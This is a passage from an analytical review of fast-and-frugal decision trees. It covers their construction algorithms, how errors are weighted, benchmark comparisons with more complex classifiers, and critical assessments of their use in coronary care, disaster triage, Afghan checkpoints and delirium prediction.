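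The recalculation makes dfan slower. On a 2015 laptop, the median time to build trees was about 0.6 seconds for Max and Zig-Zag, 2.6 for ifan and 15.9 for dfan. The delay hardly matters, but dfan can treat a chance pattern in one of the smaller groups as a real connection. In Phillips and colleagues' tests on ten data sets, dfan predicted no better than ifan, so ifan seems the sensible default unless there is good reason to expect strong connections between cues.

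FFTrees can also show how much the choice of cues depends on chance. It builds many trees from random halves of the data and counts how often each cue appears. In 100 such trees for heart disease, the three cues in the original tree were also the most common.

### Trying every exit structure in software analytics

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2018) use another method to build trees that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. In *Applications of Psychological Science for Actionable Analytics*, they write an exit structure as a string of four digits, where 1 is an exit to "defective" and 0 an exit to "not defective", and build one tree for each possible string.

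1. Split every numeric cue at its median.
2. Score each half by how well it predicts the decision that the current digit stands for, using any measure the user chooses.
3. Turn the best half into an exit.
4. Repeat with the cases that are left, including new medians, until the tree has four questions. Whatever remains after the fourth gets the opposite decision to the last exit.

The program then keeps the tree that scores best on the training data. For log4j, a logging library written in Java, one of the trees has the structure 0111, followed by a final 0. The first 0 means that a piece of code with few links to other code exits as not defective. The three 1s mean that code can exit at the next three questions only as defective. The final 0 means that any code left after those questions counts as not defective.

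For four questions, Chen and colleagues' method builds 2⁴ = 16 trees and ifan builds 2³ = 8, because they handle the last question differently. In ifan, the last cue and its cut-off are already fixed and both answers are exits, so there is nothing left to choose. In Chen and colleagues' method, the fourth digit determines whether the program looks for the half that best predicts "defective" or the half that best predicts "not defective", and the two searches can end with different cues. If they end with the two halves of the same cue, the trees make identical decisions, so the 16 trees can contain fewer than 16 different rules.

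Agrawal, Tu and Menzies (2018), in *Can You Explain That, Better?*, used the same method to find severe bugs in reports from NASA projects. The reports from one project contained about 2,000 different terms, so the researchers first used a statistical model to group words into ten topics. The resulting tree has questions on four topics, such as whether a report's share of topic 3 is above 0.65. The researchers interpret topic 3, whose main words include "unsign", "bit" and "byte", as conversion between data types. The tree is short, but nobody could apply it by hand, because the topic shares have to be calculated with the topic model.

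### Errors that are not equally bad

Chen and colleagues' method uses the chosen measure at every question. *Better Data Labelling with EMBLEM (and how that Impacts Defect Prediction)* (2019) contrasts this with the other learning methods it compares, which build the same model whatever measure the user cares about. ifan normally accounts for the seriousness of errors only at the last step, through the weight *w* on sensitivity. Phillips and colleagues found that using the weight earlier, for the cut-offs and the ranking, usually gave a lower weighted accuracy.

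The right *w* also depends on how common positives are. Suppose a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, and the data contain *P* positives and *N* negatives. The total loss is proportional to *k* × misses + false alarms, and choosing the tree with the highest weighted accuracy minimises this loss if

*w* = *kP* / (*kP* + *N*).

For the 89 hospital patients, *P* is 15 and *N* is 74, so balanced accuracy, with *w* = 0.5, treats a miss as 74/15, or about 4.9, times as bad as a false alarm. Using balanced accuracy therefore implies a judgement about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, even for someone who chose it because it sounds neutral. The original hospital tree and the one with reversed exits were equally good when a miss was 8.5 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to a *w* of 0.63.

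In the 100 invented cases, a *w* of 0.9 makes a miss 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weight, ifan selects the tree with two positive exits, which finds at least 38 of the 40 positives but raises at least 25 false alarms.

Collecting the information also costs money. In the heart disease example, the blood-flow scan costs $102.90, the question about chest pain $1 and the X-ray $100.90. The tree costs about $123 per patient on average, while using every cue costs about $300. Asking about chest pain first would be cheaper, but the 2017 version of FFTrees only reported costs and didn't use them to build trees. Phillips and colleagues expect that swapping the first two cues would lose little accuracy, but it would change some decisions because the two cues' exits lead to opposite decisions.

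A builder can also limit one kind of error. In *Learning Treatment Allocations with Risk Control Under Partial Identifiability*, Ek and Zachariah (2025) build trees that decide who gets a treatment with serious side effects. They limit the share of treated patients who don't benefit and so suffer the side effects for nothing. Within that limit, they look for the tree with the fewest bad outcomes among all patients.

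In the main illustration, patients are evenly spread between the ages of 30 and 80. Without treatment, 80 per cent have a bad outcome at any age. With treatment, the figure rises steadily from zero at age 30 to 50 per cent at 80. Treating everyone would leave 25 per cent with a bad outcome. If at most 15 per cent of treated patients may go without benefit, the best rule is to treat people up to the age of 60, and the share of bad outcomes among all patients rises to 41 per cent. Under this rule, 80-year-olds are refused a treatment that would lower their risk of a bad outcome from 80 to 50 per cent, which only very serious side effects could justify.

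Ek and Zachariah divide the records in two. They use the first part to grow trees one question at a time for a range of provisional risk limits. They try every cue and cut-off, and add a question only if the estimated risk stays within the limit. Because each record shows what happened under only one treatment, they estimate risk from the patients whose actual treatment matches the tree's choice, giving more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it. They use the second part to calculate a cautious upper bound on each tree's risk, and choose among the trees that still meet the limit. In their simulations, the limit should hold at least 90 per cent of the time.

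The guarantee depends on knowing how likely each patient was to be treated. The user can allow for hidden influences by stating how far the odds of treatment might be wrong. In a simulation where a hidden influence made the odds wrong by a factor of two, the method stayed within the limit if the user had allowed for that error and exceeded it if the user had allowed for none. The right allowance can't be determined from the data, so the guarantee also depends on the user's guess.

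### Asking experts

All these methods need cases with known outcomes, and sometimes there are none, or too few, as with the successful checkpoint attacks. In *The Robust Beauty of Ordinary Information*, Katsikopoulos, Schooler and Hertwig (2010) discuss a related criticism, that simple rules merely hide their complexity in the calculation of the cue order. They point out that people can get an order without each learning it from their own experience. One way is to ask someone who has the experience.

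Cognitive task analysis covers methods for finding out what experts notice and decide as they work. The interviewer usually asks about particular past cases, because experts often leave things out when they describe their work in general terms. To build a tree from the interviews, a builder can list the cues the experts mentioned and ask, for each one, whether a single answer could settle the decision, and which way. A cue with no such answer can't come early in the tree. The experts then agree on an order and cut-offs, and try the draft on awkward cases, such as two attackers in one car.

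Doctors in Tübingen provided the material for such a tree during the Covid pandemic, when they had to decide quickly who needed a hospital bed. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* reports that the tree combined three cues. The doctors considered an oxygen saturation below 90, or in some cases below 85, a sign of high risk, and they also treated low blood pressure as a warning. Interviews often leave such disagreements about cut-offs unresolved. Only outcome data could show how many patients each cut-off would miss.

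The wording of the questions also matters, because an exit depends on how many people with a sign have the disease, and experts easily confuse this with how many people with the disease have the sign. The physician David Eddy found in 1982 that doctors made this mistake even when the disease was very rare. For the test with 107 positive results, they might say 80 per cent when the right answer is 7 per cent. It is safer to ask for counts, such as how many of the last hundred patients with this sign turned out to be ill.

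Experts may also describe what people ought to do, as they did for the checkpoint, so a tree built from interviews can give good advice but poorly match how anyone behaves.

If outcome data become available later, FFTrees can test an expert's tree. The user types it in as ordinary sentences, such as "If age <= 35, predict False", and the program scores it as it would any other tree. A person can also build a tree by hand while looking at the data. Arbor, a free teaching tool, lets the user drag cues onto a diagram and shows the counts after each step. With the hospital data, a doctor might start with the ST segment because 39 per cent of the patients it selects had heart attacks, the highest share for any of the three cues. However, this cue alone misses two heart attacks. Also selecting everyone with chest pain catches both, but lowers the share to 25 per cent. Asking those extra patients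 about other symptoms raises it to 30 per cent without missing any heart attacks, and completes Green and Mehr's tree.

### Labels that come from people

Experts can also supply missing outcomes by labelling cases, for example by giving a diagnosis for each patient file. Because experts' time is expensive, a program may choose which cases to show them, a technique called active learning. In *Active learning with human heuristics*, Ravichandran, Sudarsanam and colleagues (2024) asked what happens if the expert labels cases with a simple rule. For each of 15 data sets with known outcomes, they used the fan method with median cut-offs to build a tree of at most three questions. The tree then labelled cases in place of an expert, and other models learned from those labels.

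The tree was more likely to label a case correctly if the case was far from the median on the important cues, as one would expect if a small difference near the cut-off can reverse the decision. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore designed a selection method that prefers unusual cases. They report an 87 per cent improvement over the best existing method, but this compares the two methods' gains over choosing cases at random. When simple rules supplied the labels, random choice had an overall score of 288.3 out of a maximum of about 393, the best existing method 289.6 and the new one 290.7. The differences are small, and the study did not test whether real experts label cases in this way.

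If some experts label cases using a rule of their own, a tree built from their labels may just reproduce that rule. The tree could then agree with the experts on almost every new case, and this agreement would look like accuracy to anyone who could check the tree only against the experts' labels.

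## Accuracy against more complex classifiers

A fair test of a tree's accuracy needs outcomes that don't come from a rule of thumb, and cases that weren't used to build the tree. *Transparent, simple and robust fast-and-frugal trees and their construction* makes a strong claim about such tests, citing several medical studies in which the trees were more accurate than both doctors' judgement and complex statistical or machine learning models, especially when the training set was small and there were many new cases to classify. The benchmarks support a weaker claim, that a well-built tree often comes within a few percentage points of more complex methods but is seldom the most accurate model when the tester sets up the alternatives with equal care.

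### Why a simple rule can predict better

A model's fit is its accuracy on the cases used to build it, and its predictive accuracy is its accuracy on new ones. A doctor who remembers the outcomes for every combination of cue values gets the best fit possible with those cues. Woike and colleagues tried this method on 11 medical data sets. On new patients it generally did worse than both fast-and-frugal trees and naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from all the cues as if they were unrelated within each class. With ten yes-or-no cues, naive Bayes has to estimate only 21 numbers, compared with 1,024 separate risks for the doctor.

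Statisticians divide the error of such estimates into bias and variance. Bias here means the error that would remain with unlimited data because the model's form is too simple, not a tendency to favour one class. Variance is the error that arises because estimates from limited data change from sample to sample. The expected squared error of an estimated risk is the squared bias plus the variance.

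Suppose that patients with a certain sign belong to two equally large groups, whose true risks are 30 and 40 per cent. A simple model has one estimate of risk for everyone with the sign, and a detailed model has a separate estimate for each group. If the training data contain *n* patients from each group, the expected squared errors are

simple model: 0.05² + 0.1125/*n*

detailed model: 0.225/*n*

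The simple model has a bias of 0.05 because the average risk, 35 per cent, is five percentage points from each group's risk. It has half the detailed model's variance because its single estimate rests on twice as many patients. The two models have equal error with 45 patients per group. With 10 per group, the simple model has an error of 0.014 and the detailed model 0.023. With 1,000 per group, the errors are 0.0026 and 0.0002.

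Each exit of a fast-and-frugal tree groups patients in this way. The hospital tree treats all 33 patients with a raised ST segment alike, whatever their other symptoms. More data would bring the variance of a detailed model close to zero but would not reduce the tree's bias, so any advantage of the tree should shrink as the sample grows.

Lumping does less harm to decisions than to estimates of risk. If a hospital admits everyone whose risk is above 10 per cent, both models in the example will nearly always lead to the same decisions. Lumping makes decisions worse only if the threshold lies between 30 and 40 per cent.

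A short tree doesn't automatically have low variance, though, if the builder picks it from billions of possible trees.

### Simulations in which the truth is known

Luan and colleagues measured the effect of sample size with artificial cases that had three normally distributed cues. Each run began with five signals and five noise cases. A model estimated what it needed from these ten, classified a new case, received the right answer and updated its estimates, until the sample reached 20, 40, 80, 200 or 2,000 cases. The ideal observer beats the trees when it has perfect information about the cues, but its *d′* was lower than theirs at 20, 40 and 80 cases and became higher only at 200. The trees' *d′* hardly changed between 20 and 2,000 cases.

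The ideal observer needs three means and six variances and covariances for each class, or 18 numbers in total. A tree needs only six, the hit rate and false alarm rate of each cue, and uses them only to order the cues.

However, Luan and colleagues fixed every cue's cut-off at an unbiased value in advance, which helped the trees because they didn't have to learn where to split. The effect of fixing the cut-offs is clear from the majority rule, which had nothing left to learn and so had the same *d′* at every sample size. In practice, someone building a tree has to estimate the cut-offs too. The simulation also left out a version of the ideal observer that ignores correlations. That version would have needed only 12 numbers and might have caught up with the trees sooner.

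The sample sizes also somewhat overstate how much data the models had learned from. The score for a sample of 80 averages predictions made after 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 79 cases. Luan and colleagues also built the models on half of each sample and tested them on the other half, with consistent results. In that analysis, a sample of 80 has 40 training cases and a sample of 200 has 100, which would put the crossover somewhere between 40 and 100 training cases.

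The trees kept their lead for longer in one set of conditions, where looking up a cue lost points in proportion to its quality. The rival model calculated after each cue whether another was worth the lost points. It needed roughly 800 cases to do as well as the best-suited trees when both kinds of error were equally bad, and 1,500 when misses were much worse. Its runs with 80 cases also took about 420 hours of computing, compared with less than two minutes for the trees.

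### Ten real data sets

Phillips and colleagues cite early tests on real data, in a 2008 article by Martignon and colleagues, as evidence that trees built with Max and Zig-Zag can compete with logistic regression and ordinary decision trees. In *Fast and frugal trees for Decision Making*, Martignon, Erickson and colleagues also found that the methods they compared performed about equally well, although naive Bayes did best overall. Naive Bayes uses every cue, so its success supports having few numbers to estimate but doesn't support stopping early.

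Phillips and colleagues ran a harder test with ten data sets from a public repository. They built each model on a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. They compared the ifan trees with models including regularised regression, which is logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks poorly supported weights towards zero, and random forests, which classify cases by a majority vote of many branching trees. The table shows the mean balanced accuracy on the test cases, in per cent.

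| Data set | Cases | Positives | Fast-and-frugal tree | Logistic regression | Regularised regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 68 | 29% | 66 | 52 | 70 | 69 |
| Audiology | 226 | 10% | 84 | 93 | 85 | 72 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 46% | 78 | 81 | 82 | 81 |
| Dermatology | 358 | 31% | 99 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Voting | 435 | 61% | 92 | 92 | 96 | 96 |
| Credit | 666 | 45% | 85 | 83 | 87 | 87 |
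| Breast cancer | 683 | 35% | 94 | 96 | 96 | 97 |
| Contraception | 1,473 | 35% | 61 | 56 | 53 | 59 |
| Yeast | 1,484 | 16% | 74 | 67 | 64 | 70 |
| Occupancy | 17,895 | 21% | 96 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Mean | | | 83 | 82 | 83 | 83 |

The trees matched the mean accuracy of the random forests while using only 1.76 cues per case, which is impressive for such short rules. However, the forests were more accurate on seven of the ten data sets, usually by one to four points. The means were equal because the trees led by 12 points on the audiology data. Without that data set, the means are 84 for the forests and 83 for the trees.

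Support vector machines, which separate the classes with a boundary in a space of many dimensions, had the highest mean, 86. This figure covers only eight data sets because the program kept crashing on the other two. The trees averaged 85 on those eight, about one point lower.

The smallest data set shows overfitting clearly. With 34 training patients and 280 cues, plain logistic regression did little better than chance, but regularised regression scored 70, four points more than the tree. So a small, noisy sample calls for some way of limiting overfitting, and a fast-and-frugal tree is only one option. The tree beat every alternative on only two data sets, contraception and yeast. Each had more than 700 training cases, so small samples probably do not explain its success there.

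Accuracy also depends on the method used to build the tree. In the same simulation, trees built with Zig-Zag had a mean balanced accuracy of 75 per cent, while those built with Max had only 64 per cent.

### Whether the alternatives had a fair chance

One reason for the trees' success may be that the ifan algorithm is designed for balanced accuracy, the measure used in the test. Phillips and colleagues ran the other methods with their default settings, which are generally designed for overall accuracy. A default random forest, for example, classifies a case as positive only if more than half of its trees classify it as positive.

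That threshold is wrong for balanced accuracy when positives are rare. With *P* positives and *N* negatives, balanced accuracy treats a miss as *N*/*P* times as bad as a false alarm. If a case has a probability *p* of being positive, one should therefore call it positive when

*p*/*P* > (1 − *p*)/*N*, or *p* > *P*/(*P* + *N*).

The right threshold is thus the share of positives in the data, which is 16 per cent for yeast. If a forest estimates a 30 per cent chance that a case is positive, that is unusually high for this data, but the default threshold still classifies the case as negative. This probably explains part of the trees' lead over the forests on the yeast and audiology data, and moving the threshold would show how much. Phillips and colleagues say that their results may not hold for other measures.

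Default settings can also hurt performance in other ways. *Talking Trees* (Yakushev, Shutova and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary decision trees with and without tuning, which meant trying different depths and minimum group sizes on part of the training data. Tuning raised the mean area under the curve from 0.66 to 0.78 over eight two-class data sets. This measure is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Default settings differ between programs, so Phillips and colleagues' alternatives might not have gained as much from tuning. Still, a comparison with untuned methods is weak evidence that simplicity doesn't reduce accuracy.

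Phillips and colleagues' program chose among the eight trees using the training half of the data, before the test, so they weren't reporting whichever tree did best on the test data. They also averaged over many splits. A single split can give a different result. On the split of the heart disease patients used as an example for the FFTrees software, the tree has a balanced accuracy of 82 per cent and logistic regression 80, but over 100 splits of the same data, logistic regression is three points ahead.

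The data sets are a more serious limitation. Nine of the ten have fewer than 1,500 cases, and researchers have for decades tested methods on several of them. Phillips and colleagues reply that no method is best for every problem, and that their simulation shows that trees can compete with complex methods, not that they always will.

### Tests in software engineering

Some of the most favourable results come from software engineering. Chen and colleagues trained trees with four questions on older releases of ten Java programs and tested them on the latest release, which is how a developer would use them. For each model they calculated

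√(((1 − sensitivity)² + (1 − specificity)²) / 2),

which is zero for a perfect model. With very few exceptions, the fast-and-frugal trees scored better than the alternatives. They also did so on a second measure, of how many bugs a developer finds by inspecting the most suspicious code first. Their results hardly changed when Chen and colleagues removed all but the quarter of the cues that developers change most often, whereas those of three other methods sometimes got much worse.

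Chen and colleagues are too generous in describing the alternatives as the state of the art. An earlier study had sorted 32 methods into four groups by performance, and Chen and colleagues picked one method at random from each group. So only one of the four came from the best group, and two came from the two worst groups.

A second test compared fast-and-frugal trees with random forests and other methods that a recent study had recommended for predicting whether developers would resolve an issue on GitHub within a certain time. Across eight projects and seven time limits, the fast-and-frugal trees came first in 43 of the 56 comparisons, including one tie.

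Here too, Chen and colleagues chose the trees by the test measure. They used only the training data, so no information leaked from the test. But the other methods didn't use the measure in training, which matters when one class is rare. In the latest release of xalan, one of the Java programs, 99 per cent of the 909 pieces of code are defective. A model that labels everything defective is almost always right but has a specificity of zero. Specificity is also calculated from only the ten or so pieces that aren't defective, so misclassifying one can change it by about ten points.

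Chen and colleagues attribute the trees' success to the "lumpy" structure of software data, which they think divide into a few regions with very different properties. They may be right. Low variance is a less likely explanation, because the trees came first at all seven time limits for a project with 6,177 issues. We would have to train the other methods for the same measure to tell whether the structure of the data or the choice of measure is responsible. Either way, a developer who cares about that measure can reasonably prefer a tree trained for it.

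Agrawal and colleagues report a more modest result for severe bugs in six NASA projects. Their four-question trees, which use ten topics, were about as accurate as support vector machines using thousands of word frequencies. They were also about as accurate as support vector machines using topics from a tuned topic model, but took about a hundredth of the time to build.

### Other models that people can read

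Someone who wants a short, readable model doesn't have to choose a fast-and-frugal tree. An optimal sparse tree is the tree with the lowest value of

share of errors + λ × number of end points,

where λ sets how much accuracy a further end point must add to be worthwhile. Modern algorithms can prove that they have found the best tree within a given depth. These trees can branch, so both answers to a question may lead to further questions.

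A falling rule list, by contrast, is a decision list with a single path, in which the estimated risk falls from each exit to the next, so the highest-risk cases leave first. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to trees that can branch, with a penalty for every question whose answers both lead to further questions. If the penalty is high enough, no branches remain. Each question then concerns one cue and has an exit, so the result is a fast-and-frugal tree with falling risks.

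Babbar and colleagues estimated how much accuracy is lost by restricting a tree to a single path. They ran branching trees and single-path lists on 21 data sets, with five random splits each, and averaged over all the models that were close to the best. The branching trees misclassified 23 per cent of the test cases on average and the single-path lists 29 per cent. The median difference was only two percentage points, but the lists lost more than eight points on six data sets, which raised the mean. On one of these, about the acceptability of cars, the error rate rose from 14 to 38 per cent.

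The figures probably overstate how much accuracy fast-and-frugal trees lose in general. If risks fall along the list and a risk above 50 per cent counts as positive, all the positive exits come before all the negative ones. The list then classifies a case as positive if it meets at least one of the conditions with a positive exit, whereas a fast-and-frugal tree may also have a negative exit before a positive one. The errors on the car data fit this explanation, because they were all false alarms. However, the lists reached a decision on positive cases after fewer questions than the branching trees did on 20 of the 21 data sets.

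Babbar and colleagues also compared their branching trees with sparse trees whose risks didn't have to fall. When classifying mushrooms as edible or poisonous, the sparse trees had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, compared with 3.0 for the falling trees and 5.3 for the single-path lists. The error rates for predicting whether released prisoners would reoffend were much closer, at 30.4, 30.5 and 31.1 per cent respectively. A more flexible model can't reduce errors much when the cues contain little additional predictive information.

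### Boosted trees and pretrained models

The most accurate methods for tabular data produce unreadable models. Boosting builds trees one after another, each to correct the errors of those before it. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) calculates that writing out 500 such trees, each with six levels of questions, would take 32,000 rules. It adds that combinations of trees are significantly more accurate than single trees.

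A tabular foundation model is a newer kind of method, a neural network that developers train in advance on a huge number of mostly artificial tables. It can then make predictions for a new table from a few examples. This weakens the old argument that a small data set calls for a simple rule, because pretraining reduces the variance of a complex model by building in reasonable assumptions about what tables are like.

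Yakushev and colleagues compared these methods on 17 data sets with at most 2,500 cases. On the eight with two classes, tuned single trees had a mean area under the curve of 0.78, while the boosting program XGBoost and the foundation model TabPFN both reached 0.84. The gap between the single trees and TabPFN ranged from 0.02 for data from a fitness club to 0.12 for marketing data. Trees built by the language model GPT-5, which could use prior knowledge of the subject, averaged 0.79.

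*FORESTLLM* (2026) tests much smaller samples. The table shows some of its results for predicting income from census data, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | 4 examples | 8 examples | 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single tree | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Logistic regression | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Random forest | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| XGBoost | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
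| TabPFN | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

As expected from the theory, boosting was useless with four examples, and a single tree did better. But the random forest and TabPFN beat the single tree at every sample size, so having few examples is not in itself a reason to use a single tree. The highest scores, above 0.8, came from methods that use a language model's general knowledge, for example about which occupations pay well.

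Neither study included a fast-and-frugal tree. The single trees they tested can branch and have to find cut-offs from very few cases, so a fast-and-frugal tree with sensible cut-offs might do better on a tiny sample. The area under the curve also puts short trees at a disadvantage, because all the cases that leave by the same exit get the same score and the tree can't rank them. This may not matter to someone who only needs a yes or a no.

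### Many weak cues

Phillips and colleagues say that fast-and-frugal trees should do badly on problems where many cues each carry a little evidence. Suppose each of nine cues is right 60 per cent of the time for both classes, independently of the others. Following the majority of the cues gives a balanced accuracy of 73 per cent, while the best tree with three questions reaches 62 per cent. Even a tree with all nine can reach only just over 63 per cent, because its first exit decides so many cases on one weak cue.

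The loss is much smaller if a few cues dominate. Phillips and colleagues give the example of an outcome that depends on a weighted sum of all the cues, with weights that begin with 100, 50 and 25. A tree can then do well using only the first three cues.

A small loss in accuracy can also mean a large increase in errors. On the occupancy data, the tree has a balanced accuracy of 96 per cent, against 99 per cent for most other methods, so its average error rate is four times as high as theirs. With almost 18,000 cases, overfitting is of little concern, and the more complex models are the better predictors.

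Phillips and colleagues offer a fast-and-frugal tree for deciding whether to consider using one. Its questions are whether a person will have to apply the rule without a computer, whether the information is expensive, whether people need to understand how the rule works, and whether a tree predicts as well as the alternatives. If a computer uses a few cheap sensor readings to decide whether a room is occupied, the first three answers are probably no, so the tree's worse predictions in the tests are a reason not to use it.

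## Trees used in hospitals, at checkpoints and in bank supervision

Doctors on a ward and soldiers at a checkpoint usually have to apply a rule without a computer, and gathering each further piece of information takes time. Supporters of fast-and-frugal trees often cite such settings as evidence that the trees work in practice. Some trees did reach their intended users, but researchers nearly always calculated the benefits from old records instead of measuring them in the field.

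### Coronary care in Michigan

In the 1990s, American coronary care units admitted about one and a half million patients a year. More than half of the patients whom hospitals admitted with chest pain did not have an acute shortage of blood to the heart, as Hagen (1997) notes in *Making Decisions About Admitting Patients to Coronary Care Units*. Lee Green and David Mehr studied a 100-bed hospital whose family doctors, in 1984 and 1985, sent 97 of 108 patients with suspected heart disease (90 per cent) to the unit, although only 24 of the 108 had a heart attack. Raab and Gigerenzer (2015), in *The power of simplicity*, blame the high admission rate on the doctors' fear of lawsuits. The hospital also encouraged doctors to use the unit for any patient with chest pain.

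Green and Mehr (1997), in *What alters physicians' decisions to admit to the coronary care unit?*, tried to reduce coronary care admissions with a probability chart rather than a tree. The chart, based on a logistic regression on seven findings, fitted on a pocket card and gave 54 probabilities of heart disease, from 4 per cent for a patient with none of the findings to 90 per cent for one with the worst combination. Green explained the chart at a staff conference in November 1987. For a year from July 1988, he and Mehr handed out the cards one week and took them back the next.

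The cards made no visible difference. Doctors sent 17 of 30 patients (57 per cent) to the unit in weeks with cards and 31 of 59 (53 per cent) in weeks without them. The rate had already fallen to 56 per cent in the six months before the trial, so the large drop since the 1984–85 records came before anyone had a card. In the six months after the trial, the rate was 64 per cent. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect. Green and Mehr estimated a 24 per cent chance of seeing no difference even if the cards had cut admissions by ten percentage points.

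Green and Mehr present the three-question tree only in their discussion section, under the name "take the best". They wanted to explain how doctors could do as well as a regression without calculating anything. Their best guess was that the conference had taught the doctors which signs to look for. In interviews, the doctors remembered the factors on the card but not the probabilities. To show that a simple rule with the right cues would be enough, Green and Mehr tested two such rules on the patients' records. One was the tree, and the other sent a patient to the unit if more than two of the seven findings were present. Both did about as well as the chart and the doctors.

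So no doctor used the tree in this study. On admission, the doctors sent 13 of the 15 patients with heart attacks to the unit, along with 33 or 35 others (the published counts allow either figure). Applied to the same records used to build it, the tree would have sent all 15, only two more than the doctors did, along with 35 others.

Later accounts make much stronger claims than the 1997 article, which contains no test of the tree in use. Raab and Gigerenzer write that doctors disliked the chart because they didn't understand it, that Green and Mehr introduced the tree to replace it, and that doctors still use the tree. They also write that the tree made fewer errors than both the chart and the doctors, who did slightly worse than chance. Keller and Katsikopoulos likewise write that the tree improved on the doctors' unaided performance. But the poor results for doctors in the 1997 article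 come from 1984 and 1985, before the conference, and doctors in the trial year did as well as the chart. The hospital may well have adopted the tree later, but none of these accounts includes results for patients treated under it.

### Triage on September 11

Emergency services have used a fast-and-frugal tree called START (simple triage and rapid treatment), which first sorts victims by whether they can walk. Keller and colleagues report that the New York City Fire Department used it on the morning of September 11, 2001.

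They give no figures on how well START sorted the victims, and such figures would be hard to interpret. If someone marked as urgent gets immediate care and survives, the care may have saved them, or they may never have needed it. A death among the people marked as less urgent would be easier to count as an error, but only if someone later matched the triage tags with hospital records. The use of START on September 11 is good evidence that rescuers will use a short tree in a disaster, but we don't know how many lives it saved there, if any.

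### Checkpoints in Afghanistan

Keller and Katsikopoulos built their checkpoint tree from military literature and from interviews with German instructors and soldiers with combat experience. They obtained the Afghan incident reports, which WikiLeaks had published, only afterwards. Two people coded 1,087 reports from 2004 to 2009 and dropped 27 on which they couldn't agree, leaving 1,060. Because Keller and Katsikopoulos built the tree before they had the test data, its results can't be due to overfitting, an advantage over the hospital tree.

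In the 1,053 incidents with harmless vehicles, soldiers injured or killed 204 civilians. NATO's guidelines listed five steps, starting with a shouted warning, but gave soldiers almost no help deciding when to go from one to the next. The reports cover incidents in which soldiers went beyond shouting.

| Highest step reached | Incidents | Civilians injured or killed |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a weapon, or a flare or similar signal | 124 | 2 |
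| Warning shot | 733 | 33 |
| Shot at the grille or tyres | 103 | 34 |
| Shots to destroy the vehicle | 93 | 135 |

Keller and Katsikopoulos calculate that the tree would have reduced the casualties by more than 60 per cent, from 204 to 78. But the 204 are people, while the 78 are harmless vehicles that the tree classifies as hostile. Each of these vehicles had only a driver, so the calculation amounts to assuming that soldiers would hit all 78 drivers and nobody in the other 975 vehicles.

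The assumption about the drivers is pessimistic, because there were actually only 13 casualties in those 78 incidents. The assumption about the other vehicles is optimistic, because there were still 35 casualties in the 857 incidents where soldiers went no further than a warning shot, the limit Keller and Katsikopoulos suggest for vehicles the tree clears. At that rate, the 975 cleared vehicles would add about 40 casualties, bringing the total to 118, a reduction of 42 per cent.

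Keller and colleagues later described the 60 per cent as a reduction in false alarms. This description is more accurate if a false alarm means firing at a harmless vehicle. Soldiers did that in 103 + 93 = 196 incidents, and 78 is 60 per cent fewer. The comparison is still somewhat biased in the tree's favour, because the reports leave out vehicles that soldiers let through after a shouted warning. The tree would have classified some of those as hostile, for example if a lone driver stopped but the car matched an intelligence report.

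Keller and colleagues report that armed forces have used the tree in training before deployment. Neither article gives casualty figures for units that had learned it. The United Nations counted 36, 45 and 38 civilian deaths in such situations in 2009, 2010 and 2011, which provides a baseline. But because these totals were small and the war changed from year to year, only a large effect would have been detectable.

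### Delirium after surgery

Postoperative delirium is a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking after an operation. It is particularly common in older patients, and those who develop it are more likely to suffer complications and die. Guidelines recommend checking every patient at least twice a day for five days, but this takes a lot of time and many hospitals don't do it properly. Heinrich, Woike and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees*, therefore built a tree to identify at-risk patients before surgery.

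The data came from 394 patients aged 65 or over at the Charité hospital in Berlin. A trained research team checked them twice a day for up to a week, and 99 developed delirium. The ifan algorithm produced a tree with four cues: an index of other illnesses, the site of the operation, a rating of general physical condition, and frailty. Just over half of the patients score above 1 on the illness index, and the tree classifies them as at risk without checking another cue. On average, it uses 1.8 cues per patient.

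The tree has a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.46. Its overall accuracy is 0.56, whereas predicting "no delirium" for everyone would be right for 295 of the 394 patients, an accuracy of 0.75. A clinic might still prefer the tree, because overall accuracy gives the same weight to a missed case of delirium as to an unnecessary check. The table shows each policy's results for these patients, with the tree's counts calculated from its sensitivity and specificity.

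| Policy | Patients to check | Cases missed | Unnecessary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nobody | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Check those the tree selects | 242 | 16 | 159 |
| Check everyone | 394 | 0 | 295 |

Compared with checking nobody, the tree finds 83 more cases but adds 159 unnecessary checks, so it is better if a miss is more than 1.9 times as bad as an unnecessary check. Compared with checking everyone, it saves 136 unnecessary checks but misses 16 cases, so it is better if a miss is less than 8.5 times as bad. The guidelines imply a ratio higher than 8.5, and a clinic with enough staff should probably follow them. A clinic that can't check everyone could use the tree to do 39 per cent fewer checks and still find most of the cases.

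These counts come from the same patients whose data produced the tree. Heinrich and colleagues also repeatedly built models on a random half of the data and tested them on the rest. For logistic regression, they set the threshold to the share of positives in the training half, which is the right threshold for balanced accuracy. Using only information available before surgery, regression beat the ifan trees in 76 per cent of the splits.

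They also built a tree for use after surgery. Its cues are the duration of anaesthesia, age and the illness index. In this setting, trees built with dfan beat regression in 62 per cent of the splits. Their mean balanced accuracy on new patients was 0.70, while the final tree reached 0.76 on the patients used to build it.

The 2022 trees did much worse on routine records. Wegwarth, Balzer and colleagues (2026), in *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, applied them to 61,150 surgical patients at the same hospital. The tree for use before surgery had a balanced accuracy of 0.49, no better than chance, and new cut-offs raised it only to 0.54. The tree for use after surgery improved from 0.53 to 0.59 with new cut-offs.

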